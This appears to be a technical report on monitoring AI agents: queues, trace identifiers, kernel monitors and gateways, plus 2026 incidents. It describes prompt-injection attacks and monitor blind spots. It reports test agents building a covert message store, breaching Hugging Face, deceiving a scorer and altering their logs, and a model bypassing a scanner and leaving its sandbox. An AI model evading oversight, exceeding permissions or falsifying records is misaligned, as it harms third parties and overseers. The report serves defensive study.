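The text may also contain instructions from somebody else. Salesforce warns that text from users can carry an attack into the system that consumes the message. For example, a customer could write in her complaint that the next agent should refund the whole order, and the first agent might copy that sentence into its message. When another program starts a Claude Code task and supplies text, Anthropic labels the text as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the task's saved prompt permits this. The label makes an attack less likely to work, but it doesn't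 identify who wrote the text, so the deployer should also log the sender.

All these messages pass through systems designed to carry them, which somebody could monitor. Agents may also leave messages in places that weren't designed for them, as OpenAI's agents did in a package service in 2026.

### Stopping an agent with a full queue

Suppose the retailer now runs its mail program all day, and the agent has a fault that makes it write apologies to customers whose parcels arrived on time. An employee halts the agent at 14:00. By then 1,200 of its messages are waiting, and the mail program handles 50 a minute. After *t* minutes, the number still waiting is:

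waiting(t) = 1,200 − 50t

The queue takes 24 minutes to empty, so customers keep receiving mistaken apologies until 14:24 unless somebody also stops the queue. The provider's log shows no activity after 14:00, so a dashboard based on it would correctly show that the agent has stopped, even though emails are still going out. If an employee notices the emails and pauses the queue at 14:10, 500 have been sent and 700 remain.

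The calculation assumes that the agent's messages are at the front of the queue and none fail. If the mail program alternates between these messages and the retailer's other mail, the agent's share falls to 25 a minute and the last apology goes out at 14:48. Messages that fail and wait for a retry can go out even later.

Pausing deliveries may not stop the emails at once, because RabbitMQ can send a consumer a batch of messages in advance. According to its documentation, 100 to 300 messages usually gives the best throughput. If the mail program already holds 200 when the broker stops deliveries at 14:10, it has four more minutes of work. Shutting down the mail program is faster, and RabbitMQ then returns every unacknowledged message to the queue. A few of those emails may already have gone out, so those customers could get a second copy after the restart.

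| Measure at 14:00 | Messages waiting in the queue | Messages the mail program already holds | Effect on other mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent, or revoke its credentials | Go out until 14:24 | Go out | None |
| Delete the agent's messages | Never go out | Go out | None, if the messages identify the agent |
| Pause deliveries to the mail program | Stay in the queue | Go out | All of it waits |
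| Revoke the mail program's credentials | Fail, and may end up in the dead-letter queue | Fail | All of it fails |

Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't stop the 1,200 messages, because the mail program sends them with its own credentials. Revoking the mail program's credentials does stop them, and may be the only option if another team runs that program and can't be reached. But every other message the program tries to send will also fail, including password resets for other customers, and the program might discard some of them. Deleting the agent's messages is the most precise measure when they carry its identifier. When they don't, someone has to read through the queue to find them or empty it entirely, which also destroys the evidence.

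The best order is probably to halt the agent, pause deliveries from the queue, copy the waiting messages, delete those from the agent, and then resume deliveries. The pause briefly delays other customers, and the employee can reverse it. This only works if somebody has permission to pause the queue at short notice, so the retailer should arrange that in advance.

When a deployer pauses one of Anthropic's scheduled deployments, later scheduled runs don't start, but a run in progress continues, and employees can still start runs by hand. *Create an active Automation from an app surface*, from OpenWork, a smaller vendor, describes the same behaviour for runs in progress. To end a run in progress, the operator has to interrupt the session. In an Anthropic session with several agents, the interrupt stops all of them unless the operator specifies one.

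OpenAI lets an application cancel an agent's current turn and keep the session's history. The application can also delete the session, but OpenAI notes that physical cleanup may continue after the session disappears from the API. Cancelling is the better first step because an investigator will want the history. An application can cancel a single response outside these sessions only if the response began in background mode, according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*.

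A "cancelled" status is also worth rechecking. Jha (2025) reported on a Microsoft forum that a background response appeared as cancelled and, a few minutes later, as completed with its full output. This is one user's unconfirmed report about an older model, so it is weak evidence of a general fault, but a deployer can easily check for the problem by looking at the status again after ten minutes.

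Stopped work can also restart by accident. A Claude Code task that loses its connection to GitHub skips its runs, but resumes automatically if the user reconnects within 72 hours. An employee who disconnects GitHub on Monday to stop a faulty task and reconnects it on Tuesday for another reason will therefore restart the task. OpenClaw can later run work it missed during a restart, whereas Anthropic's scheduled deployments never make up missed runs. The operator needs to know how a system handles stopped and missed work before switching it back on.

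### What to record for the apology email

Salesforce tells developers to log each dispatch with the agent's session identifier, a reference number and a copy of the message without sensitive values. It calls the reference number the only audit trail the agent's session will produce. This log entry records the message entering the queue. The retailer also needs a record when the mail program takes the message out of the queue and another when the email goes out.

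| Moment | What to record | The apology email |
|---|---|---|
| Enqueue | Time, agent's session and function call, idempotency key, text, broker's confirmation | Tuesday 14:03:10, session 512, call `toolu_email_01`, key `apology-48213-late-parcel`, text promising Wednesday, confirmed |
| Dequeue | Time, consumer and its software version, key, number of the attempt | Wednesday 08:00:04, mail program 3.2, same key, first attempt |
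| Effect | Time, key, recipient, final content, receiving system's reference | Wednesday 08:00:06, same key, the customer's address, the complete email, mail server reference M-88120 |
| End without effect | Time, key, reason | No entry, because the email went out |

If the customer complains that her parcel came on Thursday, these entries show that the agent promised Wednesday, that the mail program did not change the date, and that the mail server accepted the email. The courier's record would show whether Wednesday was still correct at eight. Without the enqueue entry, the retailer would know that its mail program sent a wrong date, but not that an agent wrote it.

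The mail program should write the effect record before it acknowledges the message. If it crashes between the two steps, the broker delivers the message again, and the monitor finds a second attempt under the same key. If the program acknowledged the message first, a crash between the steps would leave the retailer with no record of an email that customers had received. To limit the personal data it keeps, the retailer can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, instead of the text. Comparing hashes shows whether the text changed on the way, but not how.

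The same key has to appear in every record, because totals can mislead. Suppose the agent queues 300 apologies. The next morning, the mail server has accepted 295 emails and 5 messages are in the dead-letter queue, which adds up to 300. Matching by key might still reveal that only 292 customers received an apology, because three of them received it twice and three other messages disappeared.

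## Linking an action to the model output that caused it

The retailer can use a key to match its apology emails to the model outputs that caused them, because its own programs write every record. For most actions, different organisations write the records, and no key connects them. In the late-parcel case, the provider's log contains one call, but the payment company's ledger contains two refunds. The framework's retry caused the second refund, but the records would be the same if an employee had issued it by hand at 14:02:42. Neither record shows that the model's request caused either refund.

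Programs can pass an identifier from one to the next so that every record of a task contains it. This gives firm evidence, but every program along the way has to pass the identifier on. Otherwise, a monitor can watch the agent's machine from outside and infer which model output led to which action. This requires no work from the agent's developer, but the inference can be wrong.

### Passing an identifier along

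The usual identifier is the one that joins the spans of a trace. To carry it between programs, developers add a header to each web request in a format set by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body. W3C's *Trace Context* gives this example:

```http
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

According to http.dev, a reference site on web technology, the hyphens separate four fields: the format version, the trace ID, the parent ID and a set of flags. The trace ID stays the same in every service that handles the task, while the parent ID changes at each hop and identifies the operation that sent the request.

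For the refund, this would work as follows.

1. The harness creates a trace ID when the customer's message arrives.
2. It records a span for the model call and another for the refund tool, both with this trace ID.
3. The refund code sends its request to the payment company with a `traceparent` header that contains the trace ID and the refund span's own ID.
4. If the payment company supports the standard, it records its work as a span whose parent is the retailer's refund span.

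If the retailer's framework also recorded a separate span for each attempt, the two payments would have different parent spans within one trace. An employee's manual refund would have a different trace ID or none. This would resolve the ambiguity at 14:02:42 if the payment company saved the header with its ledger entry and let the retailer look it up, but it is not required to do either.

A shared trace ID shows that two operations belong to one task, but not that a particular model output caused a particular action, because one task can involve dozens of outputs, along with retries and steps that a developer wrote into the workflow. To link an action to an output, the record of the action also needs the identifier of the function call. Both identifiers are only as reliable as the program that wrote them, since any program can copy a header or attach a span to the wrong parent.

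The flags control sampling, which means keeping some traces and discarding the rest to save storage. One request in a hundred is enough to estimate average speed, but sampling is a bad idea for an audit. A retailer that keeps 1% of its traces and issues 1,000 refunds would have no trace for about 990 of them.

### What OpenTelemetry specifies for tool calls

Programs also need a shared format for what a span contains. Many monitoring products use the recording software and naming rules of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its rules for language models and agents include a span named `execute_tool`, for when a program runs a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out the fields, and this table shows how they would apply to the refund.

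| Field | Requirement | Value for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Required | `execute_tool` |
| Error type | Required if the operation failed | None |
| Tool name | Recommended | `refund_delivery_charge` |
| Call identifier | Recommended, if available | `toolu_refund_01` |
| Arguments | Only if the developer opts in | Order 48213, £4.99 |
| Result | Only if the developer opts in | "Refund accepted" |

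By default, the span would show that the refund tool ran, when, and for how long, but not the order or the amount. OpenTelemetry leaves out the tool's arguments and result because they may contain sensitive information. This default suits engineers looking for slow requests, but a retailer that wants to audit refunds has to change it.

The defaults also make it harder to link a tool call to the model's output. The model-call span contains the identifiers of the requested tool calls only within the model's messages, which developers must also opt in to recording. But the span should contain the provider's identifier for the response. An investigator can use it to find the response in the provider's log, but only while the provider still has the response, and then look for the tool call's identifier from that response in the tool span.

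OpenTelemetry suggests that production systems store prompts and outputs separately from the trace, with their own access controls, and put a reference to them on the span. That would suit the retailer better than copying customers' complaints into a monitoring system that every engineer can search.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model provider, version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, and version 1.41 required the name of an `execute_tool` span to include the tool's name. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release there, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post from TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic.

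The changes matter because old and new names coexist. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing recording libraries that use version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old names by default, to avoid breaking dashboards. If the retailer's refund agent uses an old library and its delivery agent a new one, a search by the new provider field would find only the delivery agent and return no error. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes teams that believe they follow version 1.37 but send older or non-standard data. He adds that OpenInference, a widely used library, is presented as compatible with OpenTelemetry but does not produce the standard fields for generative AI.

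### Where the identifier gets lost

The header has to be added before the request is encrypted. If the retailer's refund code adds it, the payment company receives it with the rest of the request. A deployer who can't change the code may use a tool that adds the header from outside the code, such as OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI). eBPF lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

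OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI* explains the limits of this method. OBI can't add a header to an ordinary HTTPS request at the network layer, because the program has already encrypted the headers by then. It instead writes the identifier into the outer part of the network packet, where only another service that runs OBI will read it. A proxy or load balancer that reads requests and forwards them in new packets discards the identifier. Programs written in Go are an exception, because OBI can add the header before encryption. OBI also doesn't pass identifiers at the network level by default. The payment company is unlikely to run OBI for the retailer, so the trace would end at the retailer's own network.

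The browser creates a different gap. The harness records a click, but the courier's script creates the booking request, without any reference to the retailer's trace. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that OpenTelemetry first officially released a kit for recording browser activity in May 2026. Only the courier could build that kit into its pages. The retailer could have its browser driver attach a trace header to every request, but the header would then appear on dozens of background requests as well as the booking, and the courier would still have to save it.

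With queues, the identifier has to travel inside the message, because no web request connects the producer to the consumer. An older version of the rules, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Messaging Spans*, recommends that producers attach this information to each message, if possible in a form that intermediaries can't change. It left the exact method to future versions, pending standards for particular queue protocols. A program that moves messages between two queues might therefore copy the text and drop the headers. The retailer can protect itself by adding the trace ID to the message body, next to the idempotency key:

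```json
{
  "key": "apology-48213-late-parcel",
  "trace_id": "0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c",
  "order_id": "48213"
}
```

The mail program must include that ID in its records on Wednesday morning. If it starts a new trace instead, both traces will look complete, but nothing will connect them.

Lost records can also look like inactivity, because an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). For example, one of OBI's recording methods for Go programs drops any span larger than 16 kilobytes without a log entry. Tool calls with long arguments are more likely to exceed that limit.

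### AgentSight: inferring the link from the operating system

When no identifier connects an action to the model output that caused it, a monitor on the agent's machine can try to reconstruct the link. AgentSight, a monitor that Zheng and colleagues built in 2025, runs outside the agent and requires no changes to it.

1. eBPF programs attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic in common software libraries. They copy prompts before encryption and responses after decryption.
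2. Other eBPF programs record when a process starts, opens a file or connects to a network address. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the processes descended from it.
3. A correlation engine links each model response to the events that it appears to have caused.
4. A second language model reads the linked trace and reports anything suspicious, with a confidence score.

The third step relies on three signals. The first is process ancestry, meaning that the agent started the process directly or through another process. The second is timing, for which AgentSight uses a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response. The third is a match between the response and an event's arguments, such as the same file name, command or web address.

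The signals would be consistent for `cat README.md`, the file-printing command from Codex. The harness receives the response and starts a `cat` process a few milliseconds later, and that process opens a file named `README.md`. If a person on the same machine opened the file in a text editor at that moment, process ancestry would rule out the editor because it does not descend from the harness.

The evidence is weaker for other commands. A build that runs for 90 seconds starts most of its processes long after the window closes, so the engine must rely on ancestry. If a model-written script computes a file name while running, the name never appears in the response and can't match. Ancestry fails when the agent passes work to a program that was already running, such as a database server. Together, the signals make a cause likely, but Zheng and colleagues go too far in writing that they "definitively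 establish" causes. The paper doesn't measure how often the engine links the wrong events or misses the right ones.

To measure how much AgentSight slows an agent, the researchers timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took 2.9% longer on average with AgentSight. The largest difference was on writing code, where the mean time rose from 22.54 to 23.64 seconds, or 4.9%. With only three runs, one slow reply from the model could account for much of that 1.1-second difference. The result is still good evidence that AgentSight doesn't slow an agent down much.

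The main security test involved prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads. The researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The agent followed the program's documentation to a web page with hidden instructions, then read a system file and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, which the correlation engine merged into 37. The second model classified these actions, with high confidence, as not fitting the task.

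This test shows that the method can work. A framework's trace might have listed only commands that ran successfully, and a kernel log alone wouldn't have contained the hidden instructions. But the test covered only one attack, and the paper doesn't report how often the second model flags a harmless run. The merged record can also be long. When AgentSight monitored six coding agents that worked together, 3,153 events remained after merging, more than most people would read.

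### AgentLoupe: labels that outlast the session

AgentSight's time window and process tree both fail when an action takes effect after the agent has stopped. The workshop paper *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) addresses this by attaching labels to whatever the agent touches.

AgentLoupe also reads model traffic before encryption and after decryption. When it detects a new prompt, it creates a numbered label for that exchange and attaches it to the part of the program that sent the prompt. The label then spreads as follows:

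- A process that starts another process passes its label on.
- A process that writes a file leaves its label on the file.
- A process that later opens or runs the file picks up the label.
- A process that sends data through a network socket, the endpoint of a connection, leaves its label there, and the receiving process picks it up.

The kernel stores these labels in its own tables, so the files don't change. Every recorded event contains a label, so AgentLoupe doesn't need to infer the event's cause from timing.

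The researchers tested two delayed effects. In the first test, an agent's session created a file, and the operating system's scheduler ran it after the session. In the second, one session left an instruction in a file, and a separate session later read it and acted on it. AgentLoupe linked the later action to the original model exchange in both tests. The first test produced 165 log entries and the second produced 126, each across five exchanges with the model.

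Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight could not have made either link. This follows from its design, since the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent and an hour is much longer than 500 milliseconds. But they haven't tested this claim, and they list a direct comparison on such cases as future work.

The speed comparison between the two tools used five runs of each task. The table includes the earlier AgentSight measurements, and the means are simple averages across the three tasks.

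| Added time | Understanding a code repository | Writing code | Compiling code | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| AgentLoupe without label spreading | 1.7% | 3.1% | −0.1% | 1.6% |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 6.7% |

The identical means for AgentSight are reassuring but partly a coincidence, because the two teams used different tasks, machines and versions of Claude Code, and their individual figures differ a lot. The negative figure would mean that monitoring made compilation faster, so small differences in this table are probably noise. The clearest result is that most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from spreading the labels, not from reading the traffic.

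Bao and colleagues state that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels are wrong, which is the most important question about it. A false link occurs when a label spreads too far. Suppose the refund agent sends a note to a database on the same server. The database process could pick up the agent's label and leave it on files that hold every customer's orders. Any program that opened those files afterwards would appear to be acting on the agent's behalf. To limit this, AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt and blocks labels from other sessions, but still records the blocked connection. Nobody has tested how well these limits work on a busy machine.

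A link is missed when the label isn't passed on. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in one machine's kernel, and the paper describes no way to send them to another. The apology email would therefore lose its label when it left the agents' server, and the mail program would send it on Wednesday without one.

To measure both errors, researchers would need runs in which they already know the cause of every event. They could have an agent perform 100 known actions while other programs do similar work, then count the correct, false and missing links. Bao and colleagues call for this kind of test, along with trials on real attacks and on agents beyond Claude Code and OpenClaw. They also haven't measured the accuracy of the language model that reviews the linked records. The model gave its findings confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90 in the two cases, but nobody knows whether findings with those scores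 are right that often.

### Servers that handle many customers

AgentSight's timing test and both of AgentLoupe's case studies involved coding agents, which suit this kind of monitoring because they usually work for one person and start a new process for each command. The retailer's refund agent may instead be one long-running program that serves many customers and sends all their refunds itself. In that case, process ancestry can't separate one customer's refund from another's.

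Timing doesn't help much either. If *r* model responses arrive each second and the window lasts *w* seconds, the average number of responses in a window is:

candidates = *r* × *w*

At 20 model responses a second, a 0.5-second window contains about ten responses that could have caused each refund request. Even the shortest window, 0.1 seconds, contains two. Matching the order number would identify the right one, but only if the monitor decrypts the refund request as well as the traffic with the model.

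AgentLoupe could have a similar problem. It attaches a new label to the thread, or line of execution, that sends a prompt. Many servers use one thread for all their conversations and switch between them while waiting for replies. If customer B's prompt goes out just before customer A's refund, the refund might get B's label. OpenTelemetry's developers have built special support into OBI to follow individual tasks in such programs, which suggests that thread labels alone aren't enough. For a busy customer-service agent, the retailer should pass identifiers explicitly and reserve operating-system tracing for machines where agents run commands.

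### What an agent's own log leaves out

Sysdig, a security company, sells a product that records an agent's tool calls and kernel events. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports the company's claim that the kernel registers about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. Others can't rely on this sales claim as a measurement, because Sysdig benefits from a high number and hasn't explained which agents it studied, how many actions it counted or what it counted as an action.

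Even if the ratio were correct, it would only describe how operating systems divide up work. One `npm install` can start dozens of processes for the same purpose, and a refund from a running server may start none. The ratio therefore wouldn't show that agents hide six actions out of seven, or how many external effects a log has missed.

Sysdig more usefully suggests treating a disagreement between the agent's log and the kernel's events as a warning. If the log lists a command that reads a file, but the kernel also recorded a connection to an unknown server, somebody should investigate. The value of this check depends on linking the two records correctly, because each false link would create a false warning.

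Operating-system tracing also has practical limits. The first stable version of OBI came out on 30 October 2026. It works only on Linux and needs either full administrator rights or a set of special permissions, according to OpenTelemetry. The kernel can't recognise business events such as the approval of a refund, so developers still have to record those themselves. An agent with administrator rights might be able to switch the monitor off, so the deployer should withhold those rights.

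### The monitoring points compared

The table applies to monitors that work properly and whose operators have permission to keep the records. It includes the browser's network record as well as the five monitoring points because that record is often the only readable copy of a request that a click triggers.

| Monitoring point | What it records | What it lacks | Who can operate it |
|---|---|---|---|
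| Provider's log | Prompts, model output, call identifiers and returned results | Retries, workflow steps and proof of the effect | The model provider; the deployer may keep its own copy of the traffic |
| Harness or framework trace | Tool executions, hand-offs, and attempts if the developer records them | Actions inside a tool that nobody arranged to record | The deployer, or the provider if it hosts the harness |
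| Browser's network record | Requests and replies, including those that a page's scripts create | The model output behind a click, and later changes by the website | Whoever runs the browser |
| Operating-system tracing | Processes, files and connections, and model traffic if the monitor can read it | Business meaning, and events on other machines | Whoever has administrator rights on the machine |
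| Network gateway | Destinations, times and volumes, and contents if it decrypts them | Local actions, and traffic that takes another route | Whoever controls the network |
| Receiving system | The effect | The model output, unless the request contained an identifier that the system saved | The outside organisation |

The deployer can usually operate the middle four, but only for machines and networks that it controls. An employee who runs a coding agent on a home computer may be the only person with access to any of them. The provider and the receiving organisation have little reason to share records with each other, so in most cases the deployer has to link the action to the model output, because only it has a relationship with both.

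### Is one network gateway enough?

A deployer might try to avoid all this by sending every agent's traffic through one gateway. An agent has to use the network to reach the payment company, the courier or the mail server. If the gateway is the only way out, one team can monitor every agent, whatever framework it uses, and the agents can't turn the gateway off.

Local actions are the most obvious exception. A coding agent can delete a folder, change a program or overwrite a database on its own machine without sending anything through the gateway. If the agent's exchange with the model passes through the gateway, the gateway could record the request to delete the folder, but not whether the deletion happened.

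Even when all the traffic passes through a gateway, one that checks only addresses cannot distinguish between actions at a permitted destination. The domain lists for browser agents have the same weakness. Such a gateway would allow a refund of £499 as readily as one of £4.99. A cloud storage company may also keep the retailer's files and a stranger's files at the same address, in which case the gateway would record an upload to either account as an upload to an approved service.

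The gateway can separate these cases only by reading the contents of the traffic. To decrypt it, the deployer has to install the gateway's certificate on every machine, and some programs will fail to connect because they accept only the original service's certificate. The gateway would then hold the same sensitive data as a raw browser capture, which makes it an attractive target. If an agent encrypts a file before uploading it, the file would still be unreadable after the gateway decrypts the request.

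Some traffic never reaches the deployer's gateway. When the model provider runs a web search or calls a remote tool server, the request leaves from the provider's network. An agent on someone's phone or home computer may use another connection. Wang of TrueFoundry concedes that a gateway doesn't record everything an agent does, because local tool work and calls that bypass the gateway need monitoring elsewhere. This concession is somewhat more credible because TrueFoundry sells gateways, although the company also offers a harness that would cover part of what a gateway misses.

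A gateway can even make linking harder if it forwards requests in new packets, because the new packets lack the identifiers that OBI put in the original ones. A trace header that the refund code adds itself should survive, as long as the gateway copies all the headers.

One gateway is therefore not enough, but it is a good check on the harness, because the retailer can compare the gateway's list of requests with the spans in its own traces. On the day of the double refund, a gateway that decrypted the traffic would have listed two refund requests, while the framework's saved state showed only one completed refund. If the refund code had added the header, both requests would have carried the same trace ID, and an employee could have found the extra payment before the apology went out.

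## What monitoring caught and missed in incidents of 2026

Comparing two lists would expose the retailer's double refund, but an employee has to compare them. In several incidents of 2026, the records existed but nobody read them for days or weeks. In another, staff read an alert and let the agents continue. Unread and missing records look much the same from outside, because in both cases nobody knows what the agent did. They need different remedies, since more logging doesn't help people who aren't reading the logs they already have.

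Most of the well-documented cases come from tests or from AI companies' internal work. Test conditions can make misbehaviour more likely, because testers often switch safeguards off and some tasks are impossible. The testers in these cases also kept transcripts and had security staff, so they may have noticed misbehaviour that an ordinary customer would miss. The cases therefore show where monitoring gaps can occur, but not how common they are in customer deployments.

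### A package service becomes a message store

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that could include a command line, Python and a browser. The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents got software from an internal package service, which OpenAI ran using a product called Artifactory.

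OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks looked for other ways to get a passing result, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were among the 198.

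These discussions had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI gives its models a messaging tool in some settings, but it had not intended these agents to communicate. Someone checking the service for software downloads would have had little reason to look for messages between agents.

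The table lists the points at which somebody noticed something, or could have.

| Date in 2026 | Agents' activity | Who or what noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reach the internet through the package service | An internal OpenAI team, around this date | None reported |
| 27 June | Scan the research network | A security monitoring tool | Staff investigate and let the test continue |
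| 4–5 July | Overload the package service | The outage, then a monitoring alert | OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Reach the internet again and start a new message store | Nobody reported | None |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 19 July | Attack OpenAI's own research systems | A security monitoring tool | OpenAI starts stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |
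| 20 July | None needed for the discovery | OpenAI's investigators, with Hugging Face | They link the two investigations |

The alert on 27 June is the clearest example of a record that somebody read but did not act on. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that the test did not need to be stopped. It took another 23 days to make the link to Hugging Face.

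On 4 July, agents sent so much traffic that the service stopped working, and the outage happened to alert responders. Quieter agents might have gone unnoticed for longer. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI preserved the old service's storage, removed the shared login details from new workloads and blocked the flaws it had found. The responders had identified the message store in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

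The agents then ran their own code on 41 of the worker programs behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. They sent some commands much as they would queued messages, by leaving them in a public dataset for a program on Hugging Face's servers to collect. A log of the agents' tool calls could show an agent writing a command, but not everything that happened after the program collected it.

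The attack on Hugging Face triggered no reported alarm at OpenAI. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests by accounts connected to the package service, after agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own systems. By then, Hugging Face had locked the agents out and published a notice about the intrusion. OpenAI had contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.

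OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and it had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. If the two companies had compared findings on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

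### What the transcripts could establish

OpenAI let outside researchers work at its offices for six days to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment for the assessment. Their remit did not include judging how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the report is better evidence of what the agents did than of why monitoring failed.

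They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many of them assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they put a lot of work into deceiving it. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer.

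The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. One agent described the package service in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents", so anyone reading the transcripts during the tests could have learned this without inferring it from network traffic. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of some agents, but mainly those doing internal coding work.

However, about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined contained tool calls that agents had altered, so the record didn't match the command that ran. Every alteration they found was a small and obvious experiment, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different logs. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published, and checking its claims was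 outside their remit. This uncertainty is another reason to store traces away from the agent's machine.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers also picked 100 random messages from the package service and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message store. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' environments had restarted. The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times to put events in order. Some agents had exchanged files outside the package service, although the researchers think this was a small share.

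The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message store. They delegated most of the reading to agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that this used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. These agents made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers acknowledge they could not rule out deliberate deception in its analysis.

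### Would OpenAI's production review have caught it?

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. The second model can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. The July tests ran without auto-review. OpenAI later applied it to recorded runs from the incident and reports that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

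This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is weak evidence that auto-review would have prevented the attack. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and doesn't say how many runs there were, how it chose them, or how often the reviewer raised false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because nearly everything an agent does in a hacking test resembles an attack. A reviewer that flagged every action would have scored perfectly on these recordings but would be useless in practice.

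A recording also can't show how agents would have responded to a blocked call. In a live run, an agent would have learned of the block and could have tried something else, as persistent agents do. An early block might instead have kept the agents from ever finding the message store. Some calls might never have reached the reviewer, because agents wrote notes to the package service using login details that OpenAI had given them for ordinary downloads.

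A reviewer that blocks most attempts at a dangerous step can still let many through when many agents try it. If it blocked 95% of attempts and 700 agents each tried once, about 35 attempts would succeed, and one successful agent could share what it had gained with the others. The 95% is illustrative because OpenAI published no figure.

OpenAI similarly says that its expanded monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is also retrospective, and the June alert shows that an early warning isn't always enough. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding a problem. If it pages the responsible teams and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, a page on 27 June should have led to a pause, because the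 responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

### From single actions to whole sequences

OpenAI had already had a related problem with a long-running model it used internally, the case in which it paused access and added trajectory-level monitoring. In an account published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI explained why checking single actions had not been enough.

In one example, a scanner blocked an action because it contained a login token. The model then found a way around the scanner, and wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it intended to do so. The scanner checked each action separately, so it missed the evidence of intent in the transcript. OpenAI concluded that a monitor also has to assess the outcome that a sequence of actions is working towards.

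In another incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results on a machine-learning benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions called for a pull request, a proposed code change, on GitHub. After spending about an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, the model opened a public pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting submissions cited it. GitHub, the receiving system, had a complete public record of the pull request, but that record came too late to keep the results private.

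The new monitor reads the run as it develops. If it finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved before. It reports, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. Rerunning the model is a better test than having a reviewer check recordings, because the model could react to being stopped. But it also meant that the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some of the improvement may have been chance.

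The rating of one missed action seems too lenient. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out without any intervention from the monitor, so it did no damage.

When OpenAI published this account, it had been using the monitor for several weeks and had observed no serious circumvention since restoring access. That finding covered one area of internal use. During the same period, the ExploitGym agents were breaking into Hugging Face in research tests. OpenAI was not yet monitoring agents' reasoning in those tests.

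### Test runs at the UK AI Security Institute

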